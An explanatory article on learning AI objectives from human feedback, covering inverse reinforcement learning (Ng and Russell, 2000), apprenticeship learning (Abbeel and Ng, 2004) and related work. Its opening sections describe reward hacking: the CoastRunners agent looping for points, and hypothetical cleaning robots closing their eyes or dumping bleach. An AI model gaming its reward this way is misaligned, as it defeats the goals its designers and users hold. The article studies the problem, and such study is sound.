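# Learning AI Objectives from Human Feedback: The Foundational Papers and Their Approaches to Specification

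## Why objectives are learned from people

Learning objectives from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from what people do or say, rather than from a programmer's full specification. It may learn from a person driving a car, a trainer pressing a button for "good" or "bad", or a reader picking the better of two answers. Researchers developed the main methods between 2000 and 2022, first for robots and game-playing programs and later for language models.

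Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, acts in an environment, receives a number called the *reward* at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The *reward function* is the rule that produces those numbers. It is one kind of *specification*, which is anything that defines what a machine should achieve. Engineers usually write the reward function by hand.

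### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what can go wrong with this arrangement in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing, and they put the game into an internal benchmark with the score as the reward.

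The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

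The agent learned successfully, but the *proxy reward* the researchers gave it did not match the *true reward*, which would capture what they wanted but which the agent could not observe. The same scoring rule had caused human players no trouble, presumably because they already wanted to win the race. The agent had no such goal. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later classed the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best, as they did in the lagoon.

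### Is the designer simply at fault?

The boat race involved one agent in one arcade game, which is thin evidence for a general problem, and OpenAI grants that easily measured stand-ins for a goal often work well. Later authors usually cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which appeared six months before the boat race example, against the view that the engineers simply should have chosen a better reward. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by the point at which things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats that sorting as a standard one, while testing three of its categories against real-world cases.

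The first category is the wrong objective function, which does harm even if the agent learns perfectly from unlimited data. The running example is a robot that cleans offices. If the designer rewards it only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward implicitly gives no value to anything else in the room. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible breakage in advance. *Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If the designer notices that good cleaning usually goes with heavy use of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

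Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that such cases only show the incompetence of individual designers. They answered that the cases have common causes. For instance, the robot sees only part of the office, so even a careful designer who computes the reward from its camera will be rewarding what the robot sees, not whether the office is clean. They also expected the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent has more strategies available and is more likely to find a loophole.

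A theorem in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) partly supports them. It applies when a proxy ranks ways of behaving even slightly differently from the true reward and the agent may behave in any way at all, including at random. Some change of behaviour then raises the proxy total and lowers the true one, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so favours no behaviour. The theorem does not show that a given learner will find such a change. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of behaviours, there are always pairs of different rewards for which no such change exists.

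A designer who has thought of every aim must still decide how much each one counts. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave driving as a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander notes that the programmer would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), try writing a reward for a car that merges into motorway traffic. Their first attempt gives +1 for narrowing the difference in speed with the nearest car and −1 for widening it, but omits how much space to keep. They add that rough rewards are good enough in many tasks. Where they are not, the designer can use human behaviour as evidence of the right weights. Drivers merge into traffic every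 day, though they could never state those weights. Clark and Amodei drew a similar lesson from the boat. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that learned from human play would have tried too, and a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

### Markov decision processes

Papers on learning rewards usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A commuter's walk home from the station illustrates its parts. She can cut across a muddy field, which takes two stages, or take the road over a bridge, which takes three.

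The *states* are the places she can be: station, field, road, bridge, home. The *actions* are the moves she can make in each state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here every move succeeds, but if the gate to the field were locked one evening in ten, the transition function would include that chance. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on where she is and what she does, not on how she got there. The *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards, so a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ.

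A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as the walk from station to road to bridge to home.

Nobody wants to write a separate reward for every state of a large problem, so authors often build the reward from *features*, written φ, which are measured properties of a state. Each feature has a weight w:

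R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Suppose the commuter cares about time and mud. The first feature is 1 in every state before home, so it counts the stages of the walk. The second is 1 in the field and 0 elsewhere. Let the weights be −1 for time and −2 for mud. Without discounting, the field route has a reward of −1 at the station and −3 in the field, for a total of −4. The road route has a reward of −1 in each of three states, for a total of −3, so it is better by 1. With γ = 0.9, the totals are −3.7 for the field and −2.71 for the road, so the road is still better. If she did not mind mud, its weight would be 0, and the field route would be better, with an undiscounted total of −2 compared with −3 for the road.

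### A model of imperfect choice

A commuter who never made mistakes would reveal which route she preferred the first time anyone watched her. Real people are less regular, and the usual model of their irregularity is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward)

To turn this into a probability, divide exp(β × reward) for the option by the sum of the same quantity over every option in the *choice set*, the options from which the person is supposed to have chosen. The number β measures how closely choices track reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes almost all the probability. With two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

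P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

so that only the difference in reward matters. The road beats the field by 1. At β = 1 the commuter therefore takes the road with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, or on 73% of evenings. A difference of 2 would give 88%. So would a difference of 1 with β = 2, which means that her choices alone cannot separate a careful chooser from one with stronger preferences.

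The two-option formula is much older than machine learning. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In their version, each item has a positive worth π, and people prefer i to j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting π = exp(β × reward) gives the Boltzmann rule.

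Bradley's interest in paired comparisons came from taste testing. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that taste has no natural measuring scale and that judges find the task easier with few samples at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, the second judge in 7 of 10. When their results are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which is no clear difference. A single scale of worth fitted to both judges would have hidden their disagreement. Any method that merges many people's judgements into one reward runs the same risk.

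The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options in 1959. He derived it from the axiom that removing options from a menu leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged. The axiom is convenient but can mislead. If the council builds a second road exactly like the first, the rule gives each road 42% and the field 16%, down from 27%, although the commuter's preferences have not changed. A modeller's inferences about her therefore depend on which options the modeller thinks she had, and for most human behaviour nobody has recorded the options.

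In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for the Boltzmann rule. They assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward. The distribution that adds the least further assumption, the one with maximum entropy, is then the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a person who falls further short. This is a good reason to start from the rule when one knows little about the chooser, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

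Bayes' rule uses the model to infer rewards from choices. It multiplies the initial probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities, called the *posterior*, are the starting point for the next choice.

If an observer initially thinks the commuter is equally likely to mind mud or not, seeing the commuter take the road one evening raises the probability of minding mud to 73%, and seeing it three evenings in a row raises it to 95%. The calculation is trivial with two candidate rewards but, as Jeon and colleagues note, often intractable over all the rewards a robot might need to consider. In that case, researchers approximate the posterior or choose the single reward that fits best.

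### Inverse reinforcement learning and three questions

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to the reward that explains it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Arora and Doshi credit him with introducing IRL and report two of his arguments for it. The first was that IRL might give scientists models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify directly. The second was that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If a bridge on a commuter's route closes, a policy that copies her habits is useless, but someone who knows how she weighs time against mud can still work out which of the remaining routes would suit her.

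The researchers who followed Russell changed most of this setting, and their proposals differ in three main ways. The human may supply demonstrations, praise and criticism, comparisons, or a hand-written reward that the machine treats as a clue. The researchers also make different assumptions about how the human produced this input: by flawless planning, Boltzmann-rational choice, or deliberate teaching. Finally, the machine may settle on one reward and maximise it, match the person's behaviour without identifying a reward, or stay uncertain and act with caution.

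In the boat race, the human input was a game score, which the researchers assumed expressed what they wanted. The agent maximised that score as though nothing else mattered.

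## Inferring a reward from optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000)

Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented algorithms for solving it. The paper begins with a Markov decision process whose reward function is unknown. The observer knows the rest of the process and has either an expert's complete policy or a finite set of the expert's trajectories. The task is to find a reward function that the expert's behaviour maximises.

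The paper kept both of Russell's reasons for inferring rewards. A McGill University lecture (2024) illustrates the scientific reason with foraging bees and singing birds. A biologist can record which flowers a bee visits but cannot ask how far it would fly for more nectar. The other reason was to build agents that learn a skill from an expert. For this purpose, Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). Economists had already worked on a similar problem for years. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connects Ng and Russell's method to John Rust's 1987 algorithm for estimating preferences from sequences of choices.

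### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards make a known policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Call the expert's action in every state a₁, relabelling the actions if necessary. For each action a, P_a is a table whose row for each state lists the probabilities of the next state after taking a there. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) set out the derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, starting with the value of each state.

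The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from there onwards. It equals the reward in that state plus γ times the expected value of the next one. This is the Bellman equation, and for all states at once it reads

V = R + γ P_a1 V

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so the entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to state j, starting from state i. Multiplying row i by the vector of rewards gives the value of state i.

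A policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads to a better expected future. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so only the next states matter:

P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, in every state and for every other action a

Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

Each row compares the expert's action in one state with one alternative. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) comparisons, each a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

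Setting R = 0 always satisfies these conditions, because the left-hand side is then zero whatever the transition probabilities are. Every policy earns zero reward, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Zhu and colleagues point out that any constant reward also works, since all states then have the same value and no action can lead to a better one.

Even without these useless solutions, many quite different rewards usually still explain the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this *degeneracy* and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. It also arises outside machine learning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes their method as inverse optimisation, the general problem of inferring an objective from decisions, where many objectives can typically explain the same behaviour.

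### Choosing one reward

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards to large ones. The resulting problem is

maximise Σᵢ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R] − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

subject to the optimality condition and |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max in every state

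Here P_a(i) is row i of the table P_a. The minimum selects the next-best action, since that alternative has the smallest gap. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the gaps could otherwise grow forever. The number λ sets how heavily large rewards are penalised. This kind of penalty tends to push many rewards to exactly zero, so a higher λ usually leaves fewer states with a nonzero reward.

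With a few extra variables, this becomes a *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. Ng and Russell show that above some threshold for λ, the best reward is zero everywhere. They recommend searching for a λ just below that threshold, which gives the simplest reward that is still informative.

### A two-state example

Take an agent with two states and two actions, one leading always to state 1 and the other always to state 2. The observer sees the agent choose state 2 every time, from either state. Staying in state 2 forever is worth R₂/(1 − γ). Starting in state 1 is worth R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ), because the agent collects R₁ once and then moves. The difference between the two values is

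R₂/(1 − γ) − γR₂/(1 − γ) − R₁ = R₂ − R₁

so in both states the optimality condition reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. The observer has the complete policy, free of error, and can learn nothing more from it. An agent that loves state 2 would behave this way, and so would one that hates both states but hates state 2 slightly less.

The linear programme nevertheless returns definite numbers. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, it maximises

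2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|)

Raising R₂ from zero adds 2 per unit to the objective, minus a penalty of λ per unit, and lowering R₁ has the same effect. When λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective all the way to the limit, so the answer is (−1, 1). When λ is above 2, either change would reduce the objective, so the answer is (0, 0). The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the heuristic.

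Other reasonable choices give different rewards. Zhu and colleagues mention restricting rewards to non-negative numbers when there is prior reason to do so. In this example, that gives (0, 1) for λ below 2. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes Ng and Russell's two preferences as choices made to obtain a unique solution. It proposes instead requiring every gap to be at least 1, then minimising the total magnitude of the rewards. Here that rule leaves a tie between (−1, 0), (0, 1) and every reward on the line between them.

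This hardly matters in the original environment, because under all of these rewards except (0, 0) the agent should go to state 2. But Ng and Russell wanted a reward because it should carry over to new situations. Suppose the agent can no longer reach state 2 but can reach a third state, whose reward is known to be 0. An agent in state 1 should move to the new state if the reward was (−1, 1), be indifferent if it was (0, 1), and stay if it was (0.5, 1). Later theorems establish more generally which rewards we can distinguish by observing behaviour.

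*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) still has to exclude the zero reward. It does so by adding examples of poor behaviour and maximising the gap between the expert's reward and the reward for those examples. The inferred reward then depends partly on evidence rather than only on a preference for wide margins, but someone has to supply the poor examples.

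### Features and sampled trajectories

A table can list a reward for every state in a small grid, but not for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore defines the reward as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight w. The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature were the only reward, so the problem stays linear in the weights.

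Because there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks the optimality condition only at a sample of them. The chosen features may also be too crude to express any reward that makes the expert optimal. Martin's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the remedy, which is to count a violation double against a reward instead of ruling the reward out.

The third algorithm applies when the observer has only the expert's trajectories. For each feature, it averages the expert's discounted total across trajectories and compares the result with the totals for policies it generates itself, beginning with a random one. A linear programme finds the reward weights that maximise the expert's advantage over these policies. The algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats.

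For example, the commuter from the previous section always takes the road, which has three stages and no mud. Suppose the first rival policy is the field route, which has two stages, one of them muddy. Without discounting, the road's value exceeds the field route's by w_time − w_mud. If weights must lie between −1 and 1, this difference is largest with +1 for time and −1 for mud, which would mean she prefers longer journeys. If the model also lets her wait at the station for up to ten stages, the best policy for these weights is to wait for all ten and then take the road.

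She never does that, so the second round looks for weights that also put her ahead of the waiting policy. Her lead over it is −10 × w_time, so the weight on time flips to −1, while the weight on mud stays at −1. The road and the field now tie at −3 and no other policy does better, so the search has no new policy to add. The weights correctly show that she dislikes both time and mud, but not that she dislikes mud twice as much as time. Weights of −0.5 on time and −1 on mud would have the right ratio, but they score worse because they shrink her lead over a ten-stage wait that nobody would consider. Abbeel and Ng later kept the loop but used it to match the expert's feature totals.

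### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the three algorithms on simulated tasks with known rewards, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Shaz-5 describes and repeats all three in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

In the first task, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower left corner to a goal in the upper right. It chooses one of four directions at each step, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal carries a reward. In the replication, the reward inferred from a trained agent's policy closely approximated the true one.

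The second task was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until it arrives. The state includes position and velocity, but the inferred reward was a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position alone. The inferred reward captured the structure of the true one. The test was favourable in one respect, because the true reward also depends only on whether the car has reached a certain position.

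The third task replaced the grid with a continuous 1 × 1 square. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise, and the true reward was 1 in a 0.2 × 0.2 corner square and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm had only sampled trajectories to work from. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

These are small problems, and none of the demonstrators was a person. Zhu and colleagues ran the first algorithm on a larger 16 × 16 grid with a 10% chance of a random move. The similarity between the inferred and true rewards was 0.85, on a scale where a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the inferred reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The other 6% are presumably ties, since the constraints guarantee that the expert's actions are also optimal for the inferred reward. The calculation took 1.65 seconds and has no local optima, which is why Zhu and colleagues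 recommend the method to neuroscientists and psychologists who need reproducible results. The third algorithm takes a lot of computation on larger problems, because every round requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged the original proposal not very practical but an important first step.

### An optimal expert in a known world

All of this assumes that the expert behaves optimally, and the first algorithm requires this in every state. Suppose the agent in the two-state example still moves from state 1 to state 2 but then mistakenly goes back to state 1. For this to be optimal, each state would have to be at least as valuable as the other. Because of this one mistake, only constant rewards fit the behaviour, and the linear programme returns zero for any positive λ.

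Sensible behaviour can have the same effect if the model leaves something out. A woman who goes to work every morning and home every evening looks just like that agent if the states record only her location. Zhu and colleagues met this problem with a simulated snake that chased a target around a 48 × 48 grid. Whenever the snake reached the target, the target jumped to a new place. They divided the snake's 2,022 actions into stretches in which the target stayed in one place and inferred a separate reward for each stretch. The inferred rewards located the target every time, but the program had been given the times at which it moved.

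*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour by letting each demonstrator fall short of the best possible total reward by up to a stated amount. A reward is acceptable if every demonstrator stays within their allowance. These allowances enlarge the set of acceptable rewards. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere but not a constant reward.

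The observer must also know the transition probabilities, including those for actions the expert never takes. Komanduru and Honorio studied the case where the observer has to estimate them. For n states and k actions, their own method needs a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk), and halving the expert's smallest margin over the alternatives quadruples that number. If the expert's action can at best tie with an alternative, no finite number of samples is enough. Even with accurate probabilities, the observer can infer the wrong reward if the expert believes the probabilities are different. If a commuter avoids the muddy field because she wrongly thinks the gate is locked, an observer who knows it is open will think she dislikes mud.

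Finally, Ng and Russell's method assumes that the expert acts only to pursue the reward and makes no attempt to inform the observer. Teachers often do try to inform. A driving instructor may brake early and turn her head conspicuously towards the mirror so that a pupil will notice, and the method would treat both actions as things she finds rewarding in themselves.

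## Matching an expert without recovering the reward (Abbeel and Ng, 2004)

Ng and Russell had to add their own preferences to pick one reward from the many that explain an expert's behaviour. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided this choice by looking instead for a policy that does about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. They warned that their algorithm might never find that reward.

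### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

This is a list with one number per feature, and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good, whatever the weights. If they differ slightly, their values also differ only slightly. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π whose own list lies within a distance ε of μ_E. Then

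|value of π − value of the expert| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|
≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖
≤ 1 × ε = ε

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The third holds because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so w has a length of at most 1. The learner does not need w, and it can estimate μ_E by averaging the feature totals in the expert's demonstrations.

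### The algorithm

The max-margin version of the algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

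Ng and Russell's third algorithm used a similar loop, but in Abbeel and Ng's method the limit on the length of w makes step 2 a quadratic programme. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it finds the widest possible gap between two groups of points. In this case, the gap separates the expert from the learner's policies.

When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection is at most ε worse than the expert under any admissible weights. This includes the true weights, but the algorithm cannot tell which policy is the good one for them. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, and with k features never needs to look at more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the learner can draw one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals within ε of the expert's. This mixture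 matches the expert only on average. If the expert is a driver who splits every trip between two lanes, the mixture might stay in one lane for half of its trips and in the other lane for the rest.

The simpler projection version tracks a single point, μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture. It sets w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the mixture to the expert, and finds the best policy for those weights. It then moves μ̄ to the point nearest the expert on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. This always brings μ̄ closer to the expert, because the best policy for w scores at least as well as the expert and so lies at least as far in the expert's direction. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identifies the procedure as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique.

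Suppose the commuter has only two routes, and takes the road on three evenings in four and the muddy field on the fourth. Without discounting, the road has feature totals of 3 for time and 0 for mud, and the field has 2 for time and 1 for mud. Her average is (2.75, 0.25). If the algorithm starts with the field, its first guess at her weights is (2.75, 0.25) − (2, 1) = (0.75, −0.75), as though she enjoyed long walks and disliked mud. The best route for those weights is the road. Her average lies on the line between the two routes' totals, three quarters of the way to the road's, so the algorithm stops with a policy that takes the road with probability 3/4.

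The policy matches the expert perfectly, although the only reward the algorithm produced had the wrong sign for time. The policy also copies her mistakes. With her true weights of −1 and −2, always taking the road would be worth −3, while she and the policy both average −3.25.

### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

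rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion until it falls below ε. If the learner has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations, it comes within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Halving the permitted loss quadruples this number, and doubling the features slightly more than doubles it. According to Ge's lecture slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A short list of weights can produce very complicated behaviour, and the learner only has to match the short list. The number of states does affect the computing time, as it did for Ng and Russell's third algorithm.

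The bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. To come within 10 of the expert with 95% probability, using 64 features, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations, far more than the experiments needed.

### The grid experiment

The first experiment used a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature and a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of the time its action failed and it moved at random. The expert followed the optimal policy.

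Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of imitating the expert directly. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where the expert had been observed and acted at random elsewhere. The second chose each action in a region as often as the expert had. The third always took the expert's most frequent action in the region. The new algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first method needed. The two region-based methods never came close, because one rule for a whole region is too crude to express the expert's policy. When the algorithm was also given the regions that carried rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

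The test favoured the new method because it had the exact features that defined the true reward and a complete model of how actions moved the agent. The three imitation methods used neither a reward nor a model of the grid.

### Five driving styles

In the second experiment, one author drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features recorded the car's position (one of the three lanes, or off the road on either side), and another ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

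The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two more drivers kept to the right-hand side, one nice and one nasty, and the last kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The collision figures below are shares of driving time.

| Style | Collisions in the demonstration | Collisions by the learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
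|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.0094 |

The nasty driver spent about 14 of the 120 seconds in collision, and the learned policy spent slightly more. Nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so Abbeel and Ng could only judge the results by eye, and they report that the algorithm reproduced the style every time. The match was looser on other measures, such as time in the middle lane, which was 47% for the nasty driver and 32% for the learned policy. The guarantee of a close match applies to the mixture of policies, not to a single policy chosen from it, so the experiment partly tested how well the researchers could choose a good one.

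The weights mostly look sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The middle-lane driver was supposed to ignore other cars, so we would expect a weight of zero on collisions, but the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight.

### What the guarantee depends on

The bound on the gap between the learner and the expert holds only for rewards that the features can express. The driving features describe the car's own lane and the nearest car in it. If a driver gave extra room to a motorcyclist in the next lane, the algorithm could not detect it. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference in any state.

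Neu and Szepesvári (2012) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the features must also have the right scale. If a programmer records a collision as 0.01 instead of 1, the true weight on collisions must be 100 times larger to express the same reward, and a gap that the algorithm treats as ε can reduce the true reward by up to 100ε. In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, the max-margin algorithm's average error in copying the expert's policy was 0.047 with the original features. The error rose to 0.070 when the researchers replaced the features with weighted combinations of them, which could still express the true reward, and to 0.247 when they added random noise. Their own method, which adjusts a reward until the resulting policy agrees with the expert's actions, kept its error below 0.02 throughout.

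Syed and Schapire note in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that a learner that matches an expert's feature totals within ε will perform almost as badly as a bad expert, even if the features are good. They trained the projection algorithm on a driver who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The driver and the learned policy both had 2.23 collisions per second.

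Their alternative requires the designer to say whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. The method looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights. When it learned from the same bad driver, it drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road. It drove the same way with no expert, so the improvement came from the designer's knowledge, not the demonstration. If the designer doesn't know which features are good and includes each one in both a positive and a negative form, this method also just copies the expert.

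In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the 2004 method as imitation that uses reinforcement learning. The step that guesses a reward acts as a classifier trained to distinguish the expert from the learner, and the learner is trained to fool it. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot reach. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. The learner then chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The 2004 paper's theorems exclude this case because they assume that the learner can do anything the expert can.

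### Copying actions directly

*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state, without using a reward. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), its main weakness is that small errors lead the model into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes further errors. One remedy is to let the model act, then ask the expert what the model should have done in the states it reached.

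In the standard analysis, the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is partly due to how errors are measured in training. If the model is trained to maximize the probability of the expert's actions, the number grows only linearly, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the model uses one rule throughout the task. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the trained models did not perform worse on longer tasks.

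Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, can be much harder to copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple copy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. This also holds for inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot practise in the environment. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Abbeel and Ng's learner did know this, which probably explains part of its lead over the three imitators in the grid.

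### Taking the reward somewhere new

Russell had argued that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Ge describes a four-legged robot that learned weights for 25 features from about 20 labelled footsteps on a simple board and a labelled path for its body. It then used those weights to plan a route across unfamiliar terrain. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reports industrial work of this kind on road networks with hundreds of millions of states, but cautions that the reward must stay the same when the destination or the network changes.

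The 2004 guarantee does not extend to such cases because it covers only the environment in which the learner matched the expert. As in the two-state example, several rewards may fit the demonstrations but disagree elsewhere. When there is no other information to choose between them, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends planning with the average of a bounded set of these rewards rather than an arbitrary one.

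The middle-lane driver's weights illustrate the danger. They are −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. If roadworks closed the middle lane, leaving the road would score higher under these weights than using either open lane. The driver spent the full two minutes in the middle lane and so never expressed that preference.

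## Demonstrators who make mistakes (2007 and 2008)

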